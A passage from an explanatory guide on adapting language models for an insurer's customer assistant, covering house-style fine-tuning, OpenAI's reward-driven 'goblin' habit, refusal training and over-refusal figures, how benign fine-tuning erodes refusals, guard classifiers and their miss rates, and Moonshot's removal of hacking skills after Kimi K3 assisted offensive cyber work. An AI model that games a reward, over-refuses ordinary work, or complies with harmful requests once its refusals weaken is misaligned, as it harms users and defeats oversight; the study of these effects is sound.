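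Each approved reply needs a matching request, ideally the customer's original message together with the policy details the handler had on screen, because the assistant will receive the same information in use. If the message is missing, a language model can describe the content of the reply, as GPT-4o did for the novels. The description has to be neutral. When Sawant prompted a model with the first sentence of a real blog post and no other information about the blogger, a judging model classed 50 per cent of the resulting texts as possibly the blogger's, compared with 22 per cent when the prompts were neutral summaries. A request that already contains the insurer's phrasing would likewise let the model copy the style instead of learning to supply it.

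Facts should stay out of the target replies. If 80 of 300 replies mention an excess of £250 and the paired requests don't, training would make the model more likely to write "£250" after "your excess is" for every customer, whatever their actual excess is. The insurer can put a placeholder such as [EXCESS] in the target and have software fill in the amount from the customer's record. Where the wording depends on a fact, such as whether the policy covers the damage, the request should include that fact, and the training set should have examples of both covered and uncovered damage.

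*EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) compared models that had to write given content in the style of a particular author. A model trained directly on the target author's texts, without separating style from content, scored 59.6 for keeping to the requested content, against 99.9 for GPT-4 with only a prompt. Its output also shared far more word sequences with the training texts. The paper's method first trains a temporary adapter on plain restatements of the same passages, to find which directions in the model's internal activity carry content. It then blocks those directions while a second adapter learns the style. This raised the content score to 68.2, reduced the copying and made the style easier to recognise. The insurer can get at least some of that benefit more easily by putting the content in the request.

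Copying is especially concerning when the training replies come from real customers' files. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on books could reproduce long passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* from a summary, while the version without that training described the same events in other words. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no verbatim copying from the originals in their excerpts, so it doesn't always happen. The insurer should still delete names, addresses and case details before training, and search the tuned model's replies for long runs of words from the training set.

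The replies should cover theft, storm damage, renewals, complaints and short thank-you messages as well as burst pipes. They should also include some refusals, since training only on compliant answers can weaken the model's ability to refuse. Marquardt and Brule drew their questions from random Wikipedia articles to avoid tying tone to subject. They also rejected any new question whose similarity to an existing one exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The insurer could apply the same filter to its customers' messages, which probably include hundreds of near-copies after every storm.

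It should then keep whole topics out of the training set for testing, perhaps all the replies about theft and subsidence. If it picks test replies at random, many will closely resemble replies in the training set, and a model that has merely memorised phrases will score well. A model that has learned the voice should be able to use it for topics it wasn't trained on, such as a stolen bicycle.

When the editors compare the tuned model with the prompted one, they should not know which model wrote which reply. They should judge closeness to the house style and usefulness to the customer separately, because results on the two differed in the author experiments. The number of pairs also matters. If the editors prefer the tuned model in 60 of 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the true preference could be close to even.

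A language model is a poor substitute for editors in judging house style. In Sawant's benchmark, a judging model listed five traits of each blogger's posts and checked the imitations for them. Imitations based on a written profile showed 54 per cent of the traits, but the blogger's own posts showed only 43 per cent. Writing the profile was almost the same task as listing the traits, so imitations scored well for following the kind of description a language model writes.

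### How goblins got into OpenAI's models

Rewards can also teach a style, including parts of it that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one case. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt instructed the model to use playful language and to discuss serious subjects without self-importance. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward to encourage answers that suited this personality. The reward turned out to favour metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

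After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. By GPT-5.4 the pattern was obvious. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, the words also became more common without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit rewarded under one prompt will appear only under that prompt.

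Reusing the model's answers then reinforced the habit. Answers with creature words scored well, so the model wrote more of them, and some of those answers went into the data for later supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI inferred this account from its records and does not describe retraining a model without the reward to confirm it, but the scores, timing and training data are all consistent with it.

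A small preference can drive such a loop. Suppose 2 per cent of the insurer's draft replies contain the phrase "rest assured", and editors approve those drafts one and a half times as often as others. If the insurer trains on the approved drafts, and the model reproduces the phrase as often as it appears there, 3 per cent of the next drafts will contain it. After five rounds the figure would be 13 per cent, and after ten, 54 per cent. Mixing in replies written by people or counting common phrases before each round would slow this down.

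OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. The filtering needed some care because most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These changes address the cause and should benefit every product built on later models, but they came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the source. For that model, the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

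The prompt patch took effect without retraining, and OpenAI published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back. But the patch only works where the instruction is present, and the habit remains in the weights. OpenAI gives no figures for how well either remedy worked. A company that notices a tic in its own tuned model can likewise suppress it at once with an instruction, then correct the training set for the next version.

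A developer can also change its models' default style as a matter of policy. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A company using OpenAI's models can no longer rely on the Model Spec for detailed rules about how they should sound. The insurer could use its approved replies and held-out topics as its own standard, and check each new model against it before its customers see any change.

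## Refusals

The customer with the burst pipe asks whether to admit fault to the neighbour. Suppose another customer asks the assistant to make up a plumber's invoice for a repair that never happened. The assistant should decline both requests, but for different reasons. Forging an invoice is fraud, and no company's assistant should help with it. The question about fault is reasonable, and a law firm might run an assistant to answer it, but the insurer doesn't want its own assistant to do so.

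Developers train their models to refuse requests that would be dangerous in any product. Some of the many products that use a model have no careful system prompt or filter, so these refusals have to be in the weights. Training also suits these refusals because the list of dangerous subjects changes slowly and the developer can spread the cost over all its customers.

A prompt or a filter is usually a better way than fine-tuning to handle requests that are out of scope for one product. Two products can share a model and need opposite rules about legal questions. The rules may also change, for example if the insurer opens a legal helpline and wants the assistant to direct customers to it.

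In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well a system prompt alone can keep a model within its scope. They turned each model into 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one that scheduled medical appointments. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, what it could and could not discuss, a stock reply for out-of-scope questions, and examples. Each assistant received 50 relevant questions and 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects.

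| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Unrelated questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |

The strongest models needed no training to stay within scope, while several smaller ones either answered almost any question or refused relevant ones. A better prompt sometimes fixed this. When Lei and colleagues added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, Llama 3.3 70B declined 98.4 per cent of the unrelated questions and accepted 98.3 per cent of the relevant ones. But the same reminder cut Gemma 3 27B's acceptance of relevant questions from 73.7 to 37.1 per cent, so a team that adds one should also check that the model still answers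 relevant questions.

The insurer's boundary is harder to follow than these because questions about fault come up in the middle of genuine claims, whereas a chemistry question plainly has nothing to do with a bank account. The insurer's prompt should therefore include examples of questions the assistant should answer, such as "Does my policy cover the damage downstairs?", and questions it should decline, such as "Should I tell my neighbour it was my fault?"

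### How developers train a refusal

The simplest way to train refusals is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. Without the harmless examples, the model could lower its loss by refusing everything. Even with them, it may learn to react to superficial features. For example, training it to refuse threats that contain the word "kill" can also make it refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

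*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways to train refusals into the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. The first was plain SFT on 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset. The second used the same prompts, but each safety answer began with reasoning about why the request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

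They measured safety as the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, using 420 requests from the StrongREJECT test and 2,000 harder ones from WildJailbreak. They measured over-refusal with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal |
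|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Plain SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Plain SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
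| Plain SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Preference optimisation | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

After plain SFT, Llama still gave harmful answers to a third of the StrongREJECT requests and now refused well over half of the harmless prompts. Plain SFT also produced the most over-refusal in all three models. Adding reasoning reduced both harmful answers on StrongREJECT and over-refusal on XSTest, most of all in Gemma, where over-refusal fell to 0.8 per cent. Explaining why a request is harmful may help a model distinguish a dangerous purpose from a dangerous-sounding word. But Gemma trained this way still gave harmful answers to 38.6 per cent of the WildJailbreak requests. Preference optimisation cut that to 3.4 per cent, but the model then refused almost a third of the harmless prompts.

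Part of ORPO's advantage may come from its training data rather than the training method. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000, in a different mixture. Nguyen and colleagues also detected over-refusals by searching for stock phrases, so their count of over-refusals could include replies that apologise and then help.

Over-refusal at these rates is not inevitable. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) ran the same 250 harmless prompts through Qwen3 8B as its developer released it. The model refused only 2.0 per cent, though the study used a different method to detect refusals. But the model also gave unsafe responses to an average of 26 per cent of harmful requests across three tests, so neither an over-refusal rate nor a safety figure is enough on its own to judge a model.

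### Judging the answer as well as the request

Training a model to either comply or refuse works badly when a request has both harmless and harmful uses. Someone who asks how car thieves operate may want to protect a car or steal one, and the wording often doesn't reveal which. A broad account of common methods would satisfy a car owner without helping a thief much.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to judge the safety of its answer as well as the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, give only general information where details could be dangerous, and decline the rest with a short reason and a safer alternative.

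The training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy and tells it to consult the policy before answering. A second model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the remaining requests and trains the model on them, along with the reasoning and answers. The model learns to reason from the policy without having it in the prompt.

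Reinforcement learning follows. One grader scores the safety of each answer, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer about car theft scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general overview might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. The helpfulness grader also scores a refusal higher if it offers a useful alternative, so the model gets a higher reward for that than for a bare apology.

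To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with ordinary refusal training and one with safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and about equally safe on the others. When its answers to malicious requests were safe, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, mainly because it offered warnings and alternatives where the other model only refused.

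OpenAI also had people compare the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without showing the raters its policy. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent; the rest were ties.

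The same pattern appeared when OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessor o3, though those models differ in more than their safety training. Failures became less serious as well as less common. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, against 42.7 per cent of o3's. In the matched experiment, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit acts.

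*ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activity as it writes so that it explains its refusals and suggests something constructive, without changing its decision to refuse. The insurer can get much of the same effect by describing the response it wants in the prompt. When asked about fault, the assistant could explain that it can't give legal advice, summarise what the policy says about damage to other people's property and offer a call with a handler.

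### Training a boundary for one product

If an insurer's prompt keeps failing to stop a model from answering legal questions, the insurer might consider training the model to decline them. López-Ávila and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen3 8B. They wanted it to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics, as a civics tutor or a public service might require.

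Researchers trained a LoRA adapter on about 40,000 manipulative requests, each paired with a refusal the model had been instructed to write. The model's refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5 to 84.8 per cent. Unsafe responses on three general tests fell from 26.3 to 0.14 per cent, even though the training data covered only politics. But over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2 to 74 per cent. Much of the apparent improvement in safety came from the model becoming likely to refuse anything that looked suspicious.

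Harmless examples reduced over-refusal, and in one comparison they worked better when the model being trained had written the answers. Over-refusal was 15.2 per cent with helpful answers from other models and 5.2 per cent with answers from Qwen3 8B itself. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them probably changes the rest of its behaviour less.

The most precise remedy was to add harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues took manipulative requests and wrote harmless counterparts on the same topic. Adding about 5,000 of these to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts near the boundary from 32.9 to 4.2 per cent. Refusals of harmful prompts fell less, from 91.9 to 87.7 per cent.

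This is a lot of work for one rule, and the result still let through about one harmful request in eight. The evidence covers one topic and mostly one model, so the insurer might do better or worse. Pairing requests is still useful without training. The insurer can write 50 pairs of requests, where the two in each pair differ only in whether they ask for legal advice, and use them to test its prompt and any guard.

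### How harmless training weakens refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model for another purpose, such as house style, usually starts with a model that its developer has already trained to refuse some requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how such fine-tuning affects those refusals. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, using only harmless training data.

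Three of the datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, contain varied instructions with helpful answers. The other two contain narrow tasks, with school maths problems in GSM8K and medical exam questions in MedQA. In 120 cases, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on 1,600 examples. In the other 18, they trained all the weights of two models on the instruction datasets. They ran each combination of model and dataset three times with different random seeds.

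They then gave every version 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged the answers. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. This happened in 81 of the 90 versions trained on instruction data, but in only 3 of the 48 trained on task data. All 3 were versions of OLMo 2 13B trained on GSM8K, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

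Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of the harmful requests before further training. It complied with between 34 and 59 per cent after adapter training on instruction data, and between 54 and 84 per cent after full fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Training on task data never raised compliance above 1.4 per cent. Results also varied by chance between runs with the same model and data, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a company that retrains on an unchanged dataset can't assume that its previous safety results still apply.

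#### What changes inside the model

A model might comply more often after training because it can no longer recognise harmful requests, or because it still recognises them but refuses less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict whether a request is harmful from the numbers inside a model at one position in the text. They fitted the probes on each original chat model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions.

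They took readings at two positions. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second came slightly later, because chat software adds a few marker tokens after the request to start the model's turn. The last of these is the final token the model processes before it begins its answer. At each position, they calculated how far apart the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

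d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / pooled standard deviation

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned version kept 97 to 113 per cent of the original separation, even a Ministral 8B version that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Just before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the others. With the original threshold, the probe now missed a median of 39 per cent of the harmful requests at this point, compared with at most 3 per cent at the end of the request.

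Across all 138 versions, the more compliance had risen, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests before the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a single version, the requests it complied with had usually moved furthest towards the harmless side. The training had evidently left the models able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but weakened the signal at the point where a refusal would start.

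A probe shows only that information is present, so this does not prove that the weaker signal caused the compliance. The separation at the end of the request also fell on requests from other sources, to a median of 84 per cent in the weakened versions. Cao and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and their claims about behaviour exclude models that reason before answering.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing causal evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They copied internal activity, one layer at a time, between a model that refused and a version of it with weakened refusals, and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied. That fits the earlier finding that adjusting only Llama 2's final layer stopped its harmful answers on one test.

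Guo and colleagues also found that refusals are much easier to damage than other abilities. As few as 100 harmless examples could raise the share of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7 per cent, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 per cent. Examples chosen to conflict as little as possible with the model's safety training did about as much damage as a random selection. However, a small number of safety examples could restore the refusals, which makes sense if the model never lost the ability to recognise harm.

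#### What this means for a house style

The insurer's approved replies are more like Dolly than like maths problems, because they are helpful prose answers to all sorts of requests, with hardly any refusals. Cao and colleagues did not test such a set or settle why some data do more damage than others, but the insurer should expect its style training to weaken refusals unless it takes precautions.

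The training set for an insurance model should include refusals of both dangerous requests and legal questions. The untuned model can write the refusals of dangerous requests, since it already handles these and training on its own wording should change it less. An editor can put the refusals of legal questions into the house style. The set also needs harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, or the tuned model may start to decline ordinary claims that mention a fire or a break-in.

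Training an adapter instead of all the weights should help preserve refusals, although Guo and colleagues found that this protection fades as the training set grows. Stopping early gives only limited protection. In the runs that Cao and colleagues tracked, the signal before the answer had fallen to half its original strength after 25 of the 200 steps, and harmful compliance had risen by 9 points of an eventual 22.

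Some training methods try to protect refusals directly. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) identifies the directions in a model's internal activity that are associated with refusing. It then trains small edits to that activity for the new task, with an extra loss that penalises any part of an edit along those directions. The resulting models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the originals and stayed competitive on their tasks. The method requires access to the model's internals and someone who can work with them, so mixing refusals into the training data is easier to try first. Whichever precautions the insurer takes, it should test the tuned model's refusals before release.

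### Guards that check from outside

Fine-tuning the assistant has no effect on a separate guard classifier, which is one reason to have both. Many guards work by putting a question to a small language model. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard that receives a text and a yes-or-no question about it. For the insurer, the question might be "Does this reply tell the customer who is legally at fault?" The guard computes a score for the token "yes" and another for "no", and converts them to a number between 0 and 1:

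s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If "yes" scores one point higher than "no", s is 0.73. The default threshold is 0.5, so the software would treat the reply as a violation. With a threshold of 0.8, it would accept the reply. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

Guards miss many harmful answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) ran five guards on a standard test with 282 harmful answers, and the guards caught between 65 and 76 per cent of them. Some guards also have fixed categories that don't match a product's rules. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 3's elections category covers only false information about how voting works. That category would be no use to a civics tutor that has to decline requests for political manipulation.

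#### Models that read a written policy

A guard model that receives its rules along with each text it checks is not limited to fixed categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two such models, with about 20 and 120 billion weights, that anyone may download and modify. The customer supplies a policy in ordinary language with the text, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that customers can set their own categories, definitions and thresholds.

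The insurer's policy might forbid replies that state who is at fault or advise a customer on what to admit, and permit replies that explain what the insurance covers. If customers complain that the assistant won't explain the liability section, the insurer can add a sentence to the policy and test it the same afternoon. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) sets out rules for protecting teenagers in this form. Developers who already used the model could adopt them by changing its prompt.

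A reviewer can also check the model's written reasoning. But reading a policy and reasoning about it for every message takes time and computation. According to TechInformed, OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that this can make the models impractical for constant use, and that classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks. The smaller model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, so hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the insurer.

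*Jev-Guard* (2026) is a faster design that checks the actions of AI agents against policies that its users can edit. It reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on 7,033 cases, with an average delay of 58 milliseconds, or 240 for the full process. In a test with a working agent, it reviewed actions faster than a language model judge, but the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks. A fast guard may be worse overall than a slow one if it blocks legitimate work.

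#### What each means costs

The main choices differ in ways that matter more or less depending on the rule.

| Means | Changing a rule | Cost per message | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | New examples, training and tests | None extra | Over-refusal, and later training can weaken it |
| System prompt | Editing a sentence | A few more tokens | Weaker models may ignore it |
| Guard with fixed categories | Retraining, or only a new threshold | A small extra model call | The categories may not fit the product |
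| Guard that reads a policy | Editing a sentence | A longer model call with reasoning | Delay |

Guards also have less context than the assistant, which works from the whole conversation and the customer's policy. A guard receives only what the software sends it. The reply "Yes, I would tell them that" is harmless by itself but is legal advice when it answers the customer's question about fault. Sending the guard the request with the reply solves this example, but not one where the question came five messages earlier. Sending the entire conversation solves more cases but uses more tokens.

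Even a guard with a low false-alarm rate can stop more good replies than bad ones, because most replies break no rule. Suppose the insurer handles 2,000 messages a day and 100 of them ask for legal advice. With a good prompt, the assistant declines 95 of those and wrongly answers 5. A guard that catches 70 per cent of violations stops 3.5 of the 5 on average. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 1,995 replies, it stops about 40 good ones, so about eleven of every twelve replies it stops are acceptable.

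The insurer could raise the threshold, but the guard would then miss more real violations. The insurer would do better to have a fast guard check every reply and pass only the 44 or so it flags each day to a slower model that reads the written policy. A handler could review any that remain doubtful. The delay would affect few customers, and the slower model would clear most of the false alarms if its judgement is reasonably good.

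Companies combine layers because fewer improper answers get through. On the same figures, the prompt alone lets 5 through each day, and the guard alone, facing 100 requests that the assistant would answer, would let 30 through. Together they would let 1.5 through if their failures were independent. The true number is probably higher, because subtly worded replies are hard for both to recognise. Layers that work differently are less likely to miss the same replies, which is a reason to pair a prompted or trained refusal with a guard from another developer.

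For the forged invoice, the insurer can rely mainly on the developer's training, as long as its own fine-tuning hasn't damaged that training, and use a general safety guard as a second check.

### Removing the knowledge itself

Trained refusals, prompts and guards all leave dangerous knowledge in the model. This matters most for models with downloadable weights. Whoever runs such a model decides whether to use the developer's prompt and guard, and Cao and colleagues' results show that even well-intentioned training can weaken its refusals. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less to reveal if it complies with a harmful request.

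Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, after tests of its previous model, Kimi K3, had shown the need. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government evaluators found that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work and that the model helped without objection. In tests by NIST, the American standards agency, K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures progress towards a working attack on flawed software. The previous leader among open-weight models had scored lower.

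*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company's launch post describes how it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) places the decision in the context of growing fears that more autonomous AI could accelerate hacking.

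The removal probably left some hacking knowledge behind. Maier explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so filtering the new data would not have removed what K3 learned in pretraining. General programming skill also helps with finding and exploiting flaws. Moonshot was trying to improve that skill, and removing it would have made the model worse at its main job.

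Data removal works best for knowledge that has few legitimate uses and that a model cannot easily work out from the rest of its training. It also affects all users equally. Developers can make exceptions to a refusal or a guard for a hospital laboratory or a security team, but if the knowledge isn't in the weights, even an authorised user can get it from the model only by supplying documents or training it further.

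The insurer cannot remove legal knowledge from a developer's model, and would not want to, because the assistant needs to understand liability to explain a policy and to recognise which questions it should decline. But the insurer can control its own training set, and it should leave out any replies in which handlers told customers whether to admit fault, however well they match the house style.

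## Domain fluency, and why new facts are a different matter

To explain a policy, the insurer's assistant has to use insurance language correctly and get the terms of that customer's policy right. If a claims handler asks it for a note on the burst pipe, a good note would call the damage an escape of water. It would follow the usual order, with the date and cause of the loss before the repair estimate, and it would establish that the policy covers the damage before working out a payment. It would also subtract the right excess, which might be £250 for this customer and £500 for the next.

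The note therefore depends on vocabulary and register (the words and level of formality a field expects), document conventions, habits of reasoning and particular facts. Domain fluency covers all of these except the facts. Training can teach a model all four, but by different methods and at very different costs.

| Part of the competence | Example | Training that reaches it | Outside alternative |
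|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and register | "Escape of water" for a burst pipe | SFT on approved texts, or the early part of continued pretraining | A glossary and samples in the prompt |
| Document conventions | The order of a claim note | SFT on finished documents | A template |
| Habits of reasoning | Checking cover before calculating a payment | SFT on worked cases, and RL where software can check the result | Written steps in the prompt |
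| Particular facts | This customer's excess | Long continued pretraining, with each fact phrased in several ways | Retrieval |

Models learn reasoning poorly from finished documents, because these often record only the outcome. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) describes how the company Baichuan handled this problem when it trained a medical model from scratch. Patient notes typically give the diagnosis and treatment but leave out how the doctor reached them. Baichuan had a language model pick out each decision in a case, collect the evidence for it, write out how an expert might have weighed the alternatives, and combine everything into one training text. The insurer's files probably have the same gap. "Declined, gradual leak" doesn't show that the handler looked at how far the staining had spread. Handlers could write out their reasoning for a few hundred cases, or they could check reasoning reconstructed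 by a model, since a plausible reconstruction may not match what the handler actually thought.

Training on a field's questions and answers can also improve recall without improving reasoning. In *RealFin* (2026), finance-tuned models repeatedly scored zero on applied knowledge and complex calculation in questions from a Chinese accountancy exam. The researchers think this is because SFT helped the models recall facts but did not teach them to reason in several steps.

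### Fluency before knowledge

Continued pretraining seems the obvious way to teach a model a field, since it uses the field's own texts. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) measured what it teaches and when. They adapted eight chat-trained Qwen models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, to German medicine by training them on 7.3 million medical documents from the German web, about 9.5 billion tokens. They then merged the new weights with the original ones so the models would still follow instructions, and tested 18 versions of each model saved during training.

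One test used multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as anatomy. In the other, GPT-5 mini compared each version's answers to 216 open-ended medical requests with those of a model without the extra training. Judged answer quality reached 90 per cent of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while multiple-choice scores took 3.5 billion.

The team fitted curves that rise quickly and then level off. If the share of the gain after t tokens is 1 − e^(−t/τ), it reaches 90 per cent when t is 2.3 times τ. For knowledge, that point comes at about 3.5 billion tokens, so τ is about 1.52 billion. At 1.7 billion tokens, when the gain in judged quality is almost complete, a typical model would have only about two thirds of its gain in knowledge.

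The statistical evidence for the gap is weak. Only six models had usable curves on both measures. Quality levelled off first in five of them, and the difference had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But other measurements point the same way. When GPT-5 mini scored separate aspects of the answers, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, while factuality kept rising until the end of training. The models' word choice, which the team measured without a judge, had completed 90 per cent of its shift after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. On questions marked against physician-written criteria, only two models finished above their starting point, the same two that had gained most clearly on the multiple-choice tests.

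A model can therefore sound expert before it knows much more than it did. If an organisation stops training once its testers like the answers, it may end up with a model whose wrong answers are more convincing than before. No doctors took part in the comparison, and most of the German test material was machine-translated, so the token counts are rough. The order, fluency before knowledge, fits the earlier evidence that form takes less training.

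*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (Ponnock, 2025) found a similar early gain in finance. Two small Llama models were trained on 400 million tokens of American company filings. Most of their improvement at predicting such text came within the first 200 million, and they still predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Ponnock concludes that the extra training mainly refined terminology and phrasing. The experiment measured only how well the models predicted text, so it doesn't show whether they got better at answering questions about filings.

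Few insurers have this much text. If a loss adjuster's report runs to 2,000 tokens, 200 million tokens would take 100,000 reports, and 1.7 billion would take 850,000. SFT teaches the same vocabulary and layout with far less text, using a few hundred good claim notes.

### Specialised models against general ones

An organisation that needs expertise can adapt a small model or use a larger general one. In an earlier study, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), the same German team raised a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 59.1 to 65.3 per cent on four medical tests. An unadapted Mistral model with 24 billion weights scored 71.9. Adapting the Mistral model raised its score to 74.9, a smaller gain. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. A hospital that must keep patient data on modest hardware may well want the adapted small model,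 but one that can run the larger model would get better results from it without further training.

#### Medicine

Many developers of medical models have reported large gains over general ones. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) checked such claims in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* by comparing ten medical language models with the models they were adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model and tested whether each difference was statistically significant. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won in 26.7 per cent of comparisons, tied in 16.7 per cent and lost in 56.7 per cent.

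Earlier studies had often used one fixed prompt for both models, or compared a medical model with something other than its own base. The training text may also explain some of the losses, because much of it came from research articles, which differ greatly from the abbreviated, error-strewn notes that doctors write. When Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models on each task, the medical ones gained an average of 1.6 per cent on exam-style questions but did not improve on clinical notes. An insurer that trained a model on policy wordings might likewise see no improvement on customers' messages.

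Extra training on a field's data doesn't always improve a model's grasp of even the field's vocabulary. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. On choosing the right definition of a term from a patient's record, the general model scored 76.1 per cent and the medical one 74.1, a difference that could be chance. On deciding whether a term was jargon, the general model scored 58.8 per cent and the medical one 53.1.

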